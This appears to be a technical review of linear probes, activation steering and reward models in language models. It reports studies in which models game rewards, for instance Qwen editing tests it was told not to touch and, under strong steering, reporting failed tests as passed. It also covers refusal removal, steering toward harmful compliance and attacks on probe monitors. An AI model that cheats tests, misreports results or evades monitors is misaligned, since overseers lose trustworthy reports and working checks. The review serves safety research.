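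Kramár and colleagues tested how much accuracy a developer loses by using a cheaper probe instead of a prompted language model. Their main measure is a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe they selected had an error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge, and it cost over 10,000 times less. The probe did much worse on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, missing 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%.

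They then combined the two methods using two thresholds. The system clears a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to Flash. When the system sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, its error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that such a combination can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. However, the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. According to Kramár and colleagues, the work informed probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini.

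### Choosing a model or an answer

A probe can also decide which model answers a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues train one probe per model to predict whether that model will succeed, and send the question to the model i with the highest value of

p_i − λc_i,

where p_i is the predicted probability of success, c_i is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.2, and a cheap model and an expensive one have costs of 0.1 and 1. On an easy question with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95, the values are 0.83 and 0.75, so the cheap model answers. On a hard one with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, they are 0.38 and 0.7, and the expensive model does. Badly calibrated probabilities would send questions to the wrong model even if each probe ranked questions perfectly.

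This router chose among five options (two small models, and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort). It matched the best option's 92% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, at about 70% lower cost. It also matched the best score on the harder AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, at roughly a third lower cost. These costs count only the models' output, but each model also has to read the prompt before its probe can score it. This makes the approach less attractive when prompts are long and answers are short.

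The probes work less well when a model reasons for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort went from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This is perhaps because the probe reads activations from before the reasoning starts, and with longer reasoning more of the work happens after that point.

A third option is to sample n answers from a model and keep the answer with the best probe score. Prasad and colleagues do this with the probes from their work on made-up claims.

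### Switching steering on

In conditional steering, a reading of the model's activations determines whether they are changed. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduces CAST, which adds a fixed vector, such as one for refusal, if the prompt matches a condition direction. CAST measures the match by cosine similarity, which is how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths. It checks only once, on the prompt, so an answer that turns harmful halfway through would not trigger the steering.

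The model may not refuse even when CAST detects the right kind of prompt, because the refusal vector is imperfect. The paper also reports that results are highly sensitive to the settings.

Other methods check more often or adjust the strength of the intervention. Angular steering rotates activations instead of adding to them, and *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a version that acts only when the current activation already points towards the target feature. *GAPS* (2026) cites DSAS, which scales the intervention by a trained probe's output, so it steers less in doubtful cases. GAPS decides at each step which individual neurons to steer, whereas the earlier conditional methods apply the full vector whenever they act.

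*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) computes the steering strength as c · h plus a constant, where h is the model's activation and c is a learned vector. This formula has the same form as a linear probe, but its training uses no concept labels. Instead, the researchers freeze the language model and adjust c until the steered model predicts example answers well. The computed strength need not correspond to any concept a person could name.

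### Does the model use what the probe finds?

One objection to relying on probes is that a model can encode information, such as the difficulty of a question, without using it. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes recovered how hard human students found a problem much better (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they recovered the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). But the probes for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the human difficulty ratings did. The quantity that is easiest to decode may therefore not be the one that matters most for the answer.

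A correlation may be enough for a monitor, which only has to raise accurate alarms, but the correlation can break in new situations. McKenzie and colleagues found that ethical-sounding language could mislead their probe, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". They also warn that attackers with access to a model's internals can deliberately target probes.

The objection is much more serious if someone wants to explain or change the behaviour, because they also need evidence from an intervention. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses both a probe and an intervention to study one decision, whether to call an external tool. A logistic probe predicts the decision from activations. The intervention adds or subtracts a difference-of-means vector, computed from activations before the model has written anything. The researchers apply it both while the model processes the prompt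 and while it writes, to test whether they can push the decision either way. A successful push would be stronger evidence about the steering vector than about the probe, because the two were fitted differently and may point in different directions.

### Could we just read the text?

Another objection is that a probe may be redundant when the behaviour is already visible in the output. In a small 2026 experiment, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on arithmetic with a faulty answer checker and learned to copy a wrong number given as a hint in the prompt. A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the hint was right every time. The probe was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.565, before the model had written anything, when an early warning would have been useful. The experiment used only one tiny model and a very obvious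 trick, but the objection probably holds wherever a program can easily check answers.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, argue that activations can give an earlier signal than the text. They fine-tuned three models on varying amounts of reward hacking (answers that exploit flaws in a scoring rule) and ran classifiers on the activations at every token. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of cases caught, ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. However, GPT-4o assigned the correct labels by reading the finished answers, so these scores can't show that the monitor detected anything that wasn't visible in the text. The monitor also averaged its readings over the whole answer before deciding, so it was no earlier than a text check in that test.

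Comparisons with a model's own judgement provide better evidence. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma write 256 attempts to deal with each made-up claim, then chose among them either by probe score or by asking Gemma to grade them. The attempts chosen by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations apparently contained information about quality that its written grades did not convey. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's predictions correlated less with those of a language-model classifier than the predictions of two such classifiers did with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

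When a probe makes its prediction before the model answers, there is also no output to read, but a predictor can still use the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes usually beat predictors based on the question's wording or length. For one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone did better than the linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.68.

McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. Either way, a probe that only matches a modest text classifier is still worth using as a first filter if it takes almost no compute to run.

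## How does activation steering work, and can it use a probe's direction?

A developer who has a good probe for a concept can use the probe's weights as the steering vector, but they often work poorly, partly because of what makes a probe accurate.

### From examples to an edited activation

The developer first needs contrasting examples. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wanted a vector for the state of a task going badly, to test whether that state makes models cheat. They had three models write stories about 50 everyday tasks, some going well and some going badly. No story involved cheating. They told the models to avoid emotional words and explicit statements of how the task was going, because the vector might otherwise have tracked distress or mentions of failure.

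The next step is to compute a direction. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues took a difference of means, then removed the main directions along which neutral dialogues vary to reduce how much the vector reflected unrelated content or grammar. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists five ways to get a direction. One is logistic regression, whose coefficients are an ordinary linear probe. Another is principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation but not which way along it the concept increases, so the researchers check that the projections correlate positively with the labels.

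Each layer gives a different vector, so the developer has to choose one. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested how well they could sort held-out stories at each layer and picked layer 51 for Qwen3.6-27B. This test finds a layer where the state is easy to read. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* notes that other researchers try the candidate vectors and keep the one that changes behaviour most. They also choose whether to steer only while the model processes the prompt or to continue while it writes.

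Strength comes next. Activations are much longer in some models than in others, so researchers often set the strength as a fraction a of the activation's length:

h′ = h + a‖h‖v,

where v is a unit vector and ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 200 and a is 0.1, the push has length 20. The same fraction can still be mild in one model and severe in another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, set their reference strength at 0.1 for a Llama and a Qwen model but at 0.01 for a Gemma model.

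Removing the projection, as in the flattery example, replaces h with h − (v · h)v. This method has no strength to tune, but a projection of zero isn't necessarily neutral. If activations on unrelated texts have an average projection of 4, removal makes the projection unusually low.

### From activation addition to concept vectors

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. They took the difference between the activations on a single pair of prompts, so the vector also picked up any other differences between the prompts. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, averages over many examples, so its vector is the difference of means, up to a scale factor.

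In 2023, Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention, which steers selected attention heads to make models more truthful. Sadeghi and Becker cite this work as early evidence that the difference of means can steer better than a trained probe's weights.

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction that separates them, and that removing this direction stops the model from refusing. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* that people often overgeneralise from such results by concluding that a direction that detects a behaviour generally controls it.

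More recent work has steered a much wider range of concepts. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train a nonlinear predictor at each layer to detect a concept, and extract vectors from it. For every training example they compute the predictor's gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the prediction fastest. They average the matrices g gᵀ and take the leading eigenvector, which is roughly the direction that affects the prediction most across the examples. They then refit the predictor to give more weight to influential directions, and repeat.

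If the predictor were linear with weights w, every gradient would equal w, and the procedure would return the probe's own direction. With a nonlinear predictor, the gradients vary across examples, so the vector summarises them.

In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (*Science*, 2026), Beaglehole and colleagues add their vectors at every layer and every token. They needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, and steered models towards particular human languages, programming languages and Shakespearean English. By adding vectors together, they also combined concepts, producing, for example, dishonest answers in verse. They report that earlier contrastive methods failed on some of the concepts they tried. MIT News quotes co-author Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan as saying that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting cannot. The researchers also use the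 vectors for detection, by feeding the projections from all layers into a second predictor. The same vector can therefore be useful for both steering and detection, though it may not be the best available for either.

A difference of means can miss a concept that changes the spread of activations but not their average. For example, if half the texts with a concept have readings of −3 along a direction and half have readings of 3, while texts without it have readings near 0, both averages are about 0 and the difference of means finds nothing. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* passes the activations through a random nonlinear map into a larger space, where differences in spread can show up as differences in the average. The method adds the difference of means in that space and maps the result back. In tests of getting models to comply with harmful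 requests, this raised the success rate by up to about 6 percentage points over ordinary mean-based steering.

### Testing whether a state causes cheating

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by editing a test it had been told not to touch. Over the ten turns before a cheat, the projection of the model's activation onto their "going badly" vector rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. This correlation doesn't show that the state the vector tracks contributes to cheating, because a hopeless task could both raise the projection and lead the model to cheat.

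They steered the model to test whether the vector had a causal role in cheating. On one task the unsteered model cheated in 97% of runs. When they subtracted the vector, cheating fell to 83% at a strength of 0.125, 39% at 0.25, 10% at 0.375 and zero at 0.5. On another task, where the model normally cheated in 41% of runs, adding the vector at a strength of 0.25 raised the rate to 87%. Subtracting a vector for desperation, or one for the task being impossible, reduced cheating less.

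At moderate strengths, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy and kept trying honest fixes for longer. As the researchers subtracted more, it pointed out the contradiction less often. In runs without cheating, it did so in 99% of its replies to a rejection at 0.25, 54% at 0.375 and 10% at 0.5. In 13 of 20 runs at 0.5, the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even just after reading that it had failed. A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would have chosen 0.5, even though the model could no longer tell that its code was failing.

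The results at moderate strength are good evidence that something along this vector affects cheating in Qwen. They are weaker evidence about what happens without steering, because the natural rise before a cheat is only about a tenth of the 0.25 dose. The state may also be partly emotional, since the half of the vector that the researchers associate with mood had the strongest effect when used alone. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reading was high in both honest failures and cheating runs, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

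Even in Qwen, the vector is better for steering than for detecting cheating, because 73% of honest runs at some point reached the level at which cheating runs typically cheated.

### Side effects at high strength

Strong steering causes damage, perhaps because it pushes activations far outside their normal range. The Qwen activations' component along the vector is normally a few per cent of their length. Subtracting half their length along the vector moves that component to around −45%, which the later layers probably never had to handle in training. Since the directions for different concepts overlap, a push this large can also change the readings for many other concepts.

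Later layers also rescale the activation to a standard size before using it, so adding a long vector shrinks the original content. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, the original content keeps 89% of its size when the vector is half as long as the activation, and 71% when they are equally long.

A vector can look effective simply because it disrupts the model more than other vectors do. Before comparing vectors, Sadeghi and Becker therefore adjust each one's strength until they all disrupt the model equally on unrelated sentences, as measured by the average KL divergence between its next-token probabilities with and without steering. The vectors may still disrupt the model unequally on the task itself, but this is much fairer than comparing vectors of equal length.

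Steering with a random vector is another useful control. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. Where the models' wrong answers were uncertain, this raised the rate of "don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random vector with the same side effect. Where the models gave wrong answers consistently, steering towards "unknown" raised the rate by only 2 to 5 points.

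### Why the best detector can be a poor steering vector

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and a concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Both coordinates also vary from text to text for other reasons. This noise has a variance of 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.8 between them, so when one is high the other usually is too.

The concept's own direction is (1, 0), which is also the difference of means. Reading along it puts the two classes 1 standard deviation apart. A detector can do better, because the second coordinate says a lot about the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels much of that noise. The score h₁ − 0.8h₂ still differs by 1 between the classes, while its variance is

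1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

Its standard deviation is therefore 0.6, and the classes are 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations apart. If the noise is Gaussian, AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88, and no other linear detector does better.

Now suppose a developer wants to steer by raising the first coordinate by 1. Adding (1, 0) does that. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −0.8), also lowers the second coordinate by 0.8, which the concept doesn't affect. If that coordinate tracks formality, the text also becomes less formal. Checking the result with the probe wouldn't reveal the mistake, because adding (1, −0.8) raises the probe's score by 1.64, while adding (1, 0) raises it by only 1.

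Fel and colleagues use terms from neuroimaging for this distinction. A "filter" is the direction that best detects a concept, and a "pattern" is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the pattern. The two coincide when the noise is equally large in every direction and uncorrelated. In other cases one can recover the pattern by multiplying the filter by Σ. In the example,

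Σ(1, −0.8) = (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0),

which points along the concept's own direction again.

Sadeghi and Becker looked for this effect in real models with a series of directions proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means and I is the identity matrix. A small λ cancels as much noise as possible, and a very large one gives the difference of means. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4) and λ = 10 gives about (1, −0.07).

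In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, detection of truthfulness and sentiment worked best with λ near the average noise variance. Detection had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 at that value, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 using the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ 10 to 316 times larger, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detection direction was in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

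How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, steering along the best detector's direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means, when side effects were equal. For sentiment, the detector's direction worked about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two worked 27% to 56% better. When the researchers used matched texts for probing and steering, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The difference of means therefore seems a sensible default, though not always the best choice.

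Fel and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained image classifiers to identify birds without relying on the background. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was about 90% when they specified the background by a difference of means, and about 80% when they used a logistic probe's direction. The same geometry can explain this gap, although they were penalising reliance during training rather than steering. In the two-coordinate example, a classifier that computes 0.8h₁ + h₂ doesn't respond to a change along (1, −0.8), since 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, but its output still rises by 0.8 when the concept appears.

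Steering vectors and probes also transfer differently from one model to another. If the second model's coordinates were twice as large as the first's, a steering vector would have to double to produce the same change, while a probe's weights would have to halve to give the same score. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use a different formula for each, with linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's performance above chance. Transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The share kept was lower for steering in 11 of 12 comparisons, though part of the loss may come from imperfect maps.

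### When the difference of means fails too

Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated fake names from real ones perfectly. But adding the difference between the mean activations for fake and real names made the model refuse less and invent more. Noise cancellation can't explain this, because a difference of means doesn't cancel noise.

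A more likely explanation is that recognising a fake name and declining to answer are separate processes in the model. The difference of means shows how the model's activations change when a name is fake, but its decision to refuse may depend very little on that change. As discussed earlier, a model may not use the information a probe finds, and a better estimate of the fake-name direction wouldn't solve that problem.

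The researchers had more success with a direction for refusal. They took the weights that turn the final activation into token probabilities, averaged those for words like "cannot", and subtracted the average for words like "Yes". Such a vector promotes refusal words fairly directly, so its effect is weak evidence of how the model normally decides to refuse. It was nearly perpendicular (about 83 degrees) to a detection direction built in a similar way. When the researchers turned the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, the model refused 73% and 60% of the fake questions in two held-out sets, and 1.8% of real questions.

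In another experiment, the same vector worked for both probing and steering. Gemma always put its JSON output inside code-block markers unless told not to. Galeone and colleagues took the output weights for an opening brace and subtracted those for the marker. The resulting direction distinguished the two formats, and adding it removed the markers in every test. This may have worked so well because the behaviour depends on which of two tokens the model writes first.

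Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detection direction and an intervention direction did not predict whether steering would work. Many different directions can detect the same concept, so the angle depends heavily on which one a researcher picks. The reliable test is to steer the model and check how its behaviour changes.

### Writing with a classifier

Some steering methods use a classifier. Inference-time intervention is fairly safe if it uses probe accuracy only to select the attention heads and takes the direction from a difference of means. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* includes a classifier's weight vector among its options for the direction, and such a vector can have the problem shown in the two-coordinate example.

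Other methods steer along a probe's own direction and use a formula to set the strength for each token. The smallest edit that raises a linear probe's score by s is

s × w / ‖w‖²,

where w is the probe's weights. With w = (1, −0.8), raising the score by 1 means adding about (0.61, −0.49). The probe's score rises by the full amount, but the coordinate that carries the concept has moved only 0.61. Sadeghi and Becker note that one of the papers proposing such a method itself warns that decoding a concept linearly doesn't guarantee linear control over it.

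A developer can also steer along the gradient of a classifier's prediction. For a logistic probe that gives the concept a probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to the activation is (1 − p)w. The gradient shrinks as p rises, from 0.5w at p = 0.5 to 0.01w at p = 0.99, but it always points along w. With a nonlinear classifier, the gradient's direction depends on the current activation.

Plug-and-play language models, a method from 2019, use a classifier's gradient to steer activations during generation. The small classifier reads the language model's final activations and estimates whether the text has some attribute, such as a positive tone. Before predicting each new token, the method follows the gradient back through the language model and adjusts the stored activations of earlier tokens in a few small steps. A KL penalty discourages large departures from the unsteered model.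 The method both reads and writes activations at inference time and leaves the weights unchanged. Because the gradient passes through the language model's own layers, the edit need not point along the classifier's weights. The edit is still chosen to raise the classifier's score, though, and it can do that without giving the text the attribute.

Better gradients may not help, because one added vector may not be able to make a model right about many different questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven attempts to steer a model towards correct answers. They included steering along a probe's weights, the gradient of a probe's score, and the difference between average activations on successful and unsuccessful answers. All seven changed the outputs, but none consistently improved success on new questions. The tests were small, and the difference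 of means failed along with the probe, so they don't favour either method. Another of the seven attempts used reinforcement learning to train a small add-on to the model, which earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 held-out tasks.

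## Is a reward model a kind of probe?

A standard reward model is a language model with a linear probe on its last layer, but developers usually train the language model and the probe together. This joint training affects what we can infer from the score about the underlying language model and how much labelled data the reward model needs.

### One score in place of a vocabulary

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) splits a language model into a backbone, which computes the final activation h, and an unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, a developer replaces the matrix with a single row of weights w, which *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, calls a score head. The score of a response is

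r = w · h,

usually with h taken at the response's last token. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, w has 2,048 entries. This is the formula for a linear probe without the offset b.

To learn from preference pairs, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that response A beats response B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

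If A scores 2.6 and B scores 1.1, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss for the pair is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Training adjusts w, and usually the backbone too, to lower the average loss.

Scores of 102.6 and 101.1 would give the same 82%, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that this training leaves the reward free to shift by a different amount on each prompt. A reward of 0.8 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the reward for another response to the same prompt, whereas an output of 0.8 from a calibrated flattery probe means an 80% chance of flattery.

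### The same calculation with different labels

Suppose the backbone is frozen, w is (0.6, 0.8), and two responses have activations (3, 1) and (0.5, 1). Their scores are 2.6 and 1.1, a difference of 1.5. Subtracting the activations first gives (2.5, 0), and multiplying that by w also gives 1.5. On a frozen backbone, Bradley–Terry training is therefore logistic regression on differences between activations. It uses the same loss as an ordinary yes-or-no probe, and any offset b cancels in the subtraction.

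The head's weight vector, w, is also closely related to the difference of means. Li and colleagues show that, with the simplest penalty on the size of w, the best w is proportional to a weighted average of the difference vectors. A pair counts for more if the head is still likely to rank it wrongly. A very strong penalty keeps w near zero, so every pair has nearly the same weight, and w points along the average activation of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. A developer could use that direction as a contrastive steering vector.

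Probes and reward models usually differ in their labels. In this example, w is the flattery direction from earlier, which a reward model could easily learn if labellers liked being flattered. A preference label records which response somebody chose, but not why. The choice may depend on accuracy, tone and length together, and the head learns whatever mixture predicts it. If the label names a concept, a researcher can at least collect new examples of that concept and check the probe against them.

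Some labels mark a named property that is also a judgement of quality. Prasad and colleagues, for example, train probes on a grader's verdicts about whether an attempt properly dealt with a made-up claim.

### From a trained network to a borrowed one

Researchers often keep probes simple. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the usual reason: a linear probe can read what an activation encodes but is too simple to learn the task itself. A fully trained reward model, by contrast, can develop features that the original network lacked, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what the original network represented.

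There are several designs between these two:

| Scorer | What fitting changes | What the labels describe | Whose activations it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Backbone and head | Preferences | Its own |
| Frozen network with a trained head | Head | Preferences | A frozen model's |
| Caption scorer of Li and colleagues | Head | Whether a caption is the original or an altered copy | A frozen model's, at an intermediate layer |
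| Reward probes of Prasad and colleagues | Small probes | Whether an attempt dealt with a made-up claim | Those of the policy's frozen starting model |
| Probe on the policy itself | Probe | Usually a named concept | The policy's own |

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) notes that researchers often call the frozen-network design "linear probing", and by that usage this kind of reward model is a probe.

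In both the top and bottom rows of the table, the network under the linear layer changes during training. Training a standard reward model changes that network to make the scores more accurate, but when a probe on the policy's own activations supplies the reward, training pushes the scores up whether or not they stay accurate. Reading activations from a frozen model avoids this. Fel and colleagues found that policies solved more puzzles honestly when the direction and activations came from a frozen base model.

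Freezing the backbone can reduce accuracy, depending on the training data. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compared the two designs on 8,000 preference pairs. On test pairs like the training data, full training reached 66.1% accuracy and the frozen network 62.2%. On one unfamiliar test set the frozen network led by 68.8% to 65.1%, and on another the two were level. According to the paper, full training can overtake the frozen network when there is enough data. The paper's own method trained the whole network while penalising changes that would spoil the original features, and it beat both designs on all three tests.

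Results from freezing only part of the network are also mixed. *GRAM* (2025) reports a gain of 2.6 points on the RewardBench benchmark for a model with 8 billion parameters but no similar gain for one with 3 billion. Freezing could lower accuracy on familiar data.

Li and colleagues trained a linear head on a frozen Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to score descriptions of images. They made the training pairs by taking captions from the web and altering a detail in each, such as changing a red fence to a blue one, so no human had to state a preference. On the benchmark VL-RewardBench, their largest version agreed with the human label on 72.4% of pairs, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o acting as a judge. Fitting the head took about a thousandth of the computation of full fine-tuning.

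On the 4-billion-parameter model, a head on the best layer scored 5.8 points higher than one on the last layer, where a standard reward model has its head. The choice of layer probably matters less with full training, which can bring useful information up to the last layer. Training only the head did about as well as full training on the altered captions, but on ordinary preference-style pairs Li and colleagues gained 11 points by training the backbone as well.

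### Does a small probe learn fewer spurious patterns?

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their probe reward, like a reward model, is learned from labelled data. They still prefer the probe, arguing that a large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which will fail on new responses or be exploited by the policy. A very small probe can fit the labels in far fewer ways. It also starts from features the language model has already learned, so it should need fewer labels.

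The claim about needing fewer labels looks sound. The caption results are consistent with it, and so is the frozen network's lead on one unfamiliar test set after training on 8,000 pairs. However, Prasad and colleagues mainly compare their probes with Gemma grading its own attempts, which doesn't show that the probes do better than a trained reward model.

The claim about spurious patterns is weaker, because a linear head can overfit a small dataset. A head with 2,048 weights can fit any choices on 2,048 pairs, even random ones, as long as no pair's activation difference is a linear combination of the others. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* found that a penalty that pushes most of the head's weights to zero improved accuracy on new pairs.

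More data doesn't help if the spurious pattern is easy to read from the activations, as length and style often are. Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer captions written by people to captions written by a model. The two kinds differed in style and length as well as accuracy, and the head picked up those differences. It scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers used it to choose among captions, it consistently favoured those with more invented objects. Another head learned to prefer an image's real caption to the caption of a different image. It was right on 99% of its training pairs but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model, because it had strengthened a shortcut based on length and style.

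Even the better recipe left some sensitivity to response length. In one benchmark category where the result depended on length, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 19%. The two heads had learned opposite relationships with length from the same kind of training pairs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also found that simple logistic probes were highly sensitive to response length.

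A small head can learn a different reward depending on its training data. Li and colleagues trained two heads on different subsets of the altered captions, split by how visible the change was to another image-and-text model. The heads scored almost the same on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%), but on VL-RewardBench the first was better at judging reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%) and the second at judging hallucinations (78.4% against 72.0%).

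The choice of training pairs seems to matter at least as much as the size of the probe. Li and colleagues retrained the head on the policy's own captions and answers, using an automatic check to mark which were right. Picking captions with this head cut the share that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 percentage points compared with the policy's default captions. The earlier heads had brought no such improvement, yet the retrained head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, lower than the earlier heads'. The check and the final measure both counted absent objects, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error. Still, a small probe trained on the wrong comparisons will reward the wrong outputs, and it may score well on a benchmark anyway.

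### Reward information in hidden states

The methods above all add a scorer to a network, whereas *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* examines whether ordinary language models already track how well they are doing. The paper trains a probe to predict the value of a partly written answer, the chance that the model will be correct if it continues from there. The value is a forecast of the reward. The reward for a maths answer is 1 or 0 and arrives at the end, while the value might be 0.3 after the first line and 0.8 after the model finds a useful trick.

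The probe is a small nonlinear network trained by temporal-difference learning. Each prediction is trained to match the prediction one token later, and the last is trained to match the actual result. After training, the researchers removed the probe's least important inputs, and it still worked about as well with less than 1% of the activation's coordinates. They call these remaining coordinates "value neurons".

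Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the whole activation and 0.62 for question length. That isn't a large lead, especially as the researchers used the best number of coordinates in each case. For the smallest model, question length did better than the probe on both benchmarks. By the end of an answer, the probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

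The paper also tested whether the model uses these coordinates. Setting the top 1% to zero in a single layer cut one model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers tested. Zeroing random coordinates barely changed accuracy. In one of those layers, zeroing the top 1% left performance on two tests of factual recall roughly unchanged.

This result is suggestive, but the researchers call it preliminary. They warn that the selected coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and zeroing large activations could cause damage regardless of what they represent. The factual tests are some evidence against that explanation, though factual answers are also shorter, which gives errors less room to build up. The result is also a little surprising, since individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role in principle.

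The researchers trained another probe to predict the change in value from one paragraph to the next. If a paragraph raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, its score should be about 0.5. At inference time, the probe could serve as a process reward model, which scores steps instead of whole answers. The model wrote four versions of each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for keeping a random version and 67.3% for the best alternative. Here a probe on the model's own activations replaces a separately trained reward model, without changing the model's weights.

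In those experiments, the rewarded answer was also the correct one. If the reward is flawed, the two can differ, and "reward information" becomes ambiguous. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with an imperfect reward. It reports that models learn to predict what the evaluator will accept, including when that differs from what is correct, and that removing the related activation directions reduces cheating. A probe trained on such an evaluator's verdicts might track acceptance when the developer wanted it to track correctness.

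### A probe that doesn't set the reward

A value estimate can also help reinforcement learning without being part of the reward. Developers usually subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the policy's average reward on the prompt, from the reward R that a response actually earned. The update is then the average of

(R − b) × gradient of log π(response).

Suppose a prompt has one right answer, with a reward of 1, and one wrong answer, with a reward of 0. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and a single weight sets the log-odds of the right answer. The gradient of log π is then 0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, the right answer contributes 0.5 to the update and the wrong one contributes 0, so the average is 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the right answer contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the wrong one contributes −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25. The average is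 the same, but every sample now gives exactly that value, whereas real baselines remove only part of the noise.

If b is the same for every response to a prompt, subtracting it doesn't change the average update. The responses' probabilities must add up to 1, so b's upward and downward pushes on them cancel. They may not cancel if b depends on the response. For example, if b came from a probe that could tell perfectly, from a response's own activations, whether the response was right, b would always equal R, R − b would always be 0, and the policy would learn nothing.

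*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use such a probe anyway. The method, POISE, samples two answers to each prompt and computes the baseline for each answer from the activations of the other. The probe is a linear regression on activations from layer 19, averaged over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, plus three measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. The researchers refit it on recent answers at every training step. It is trained to predict the other answer's reward, so it learns how well the policy does on the prompt rather than whether a particular answer is right. A program that checks the answers supplies the reward.

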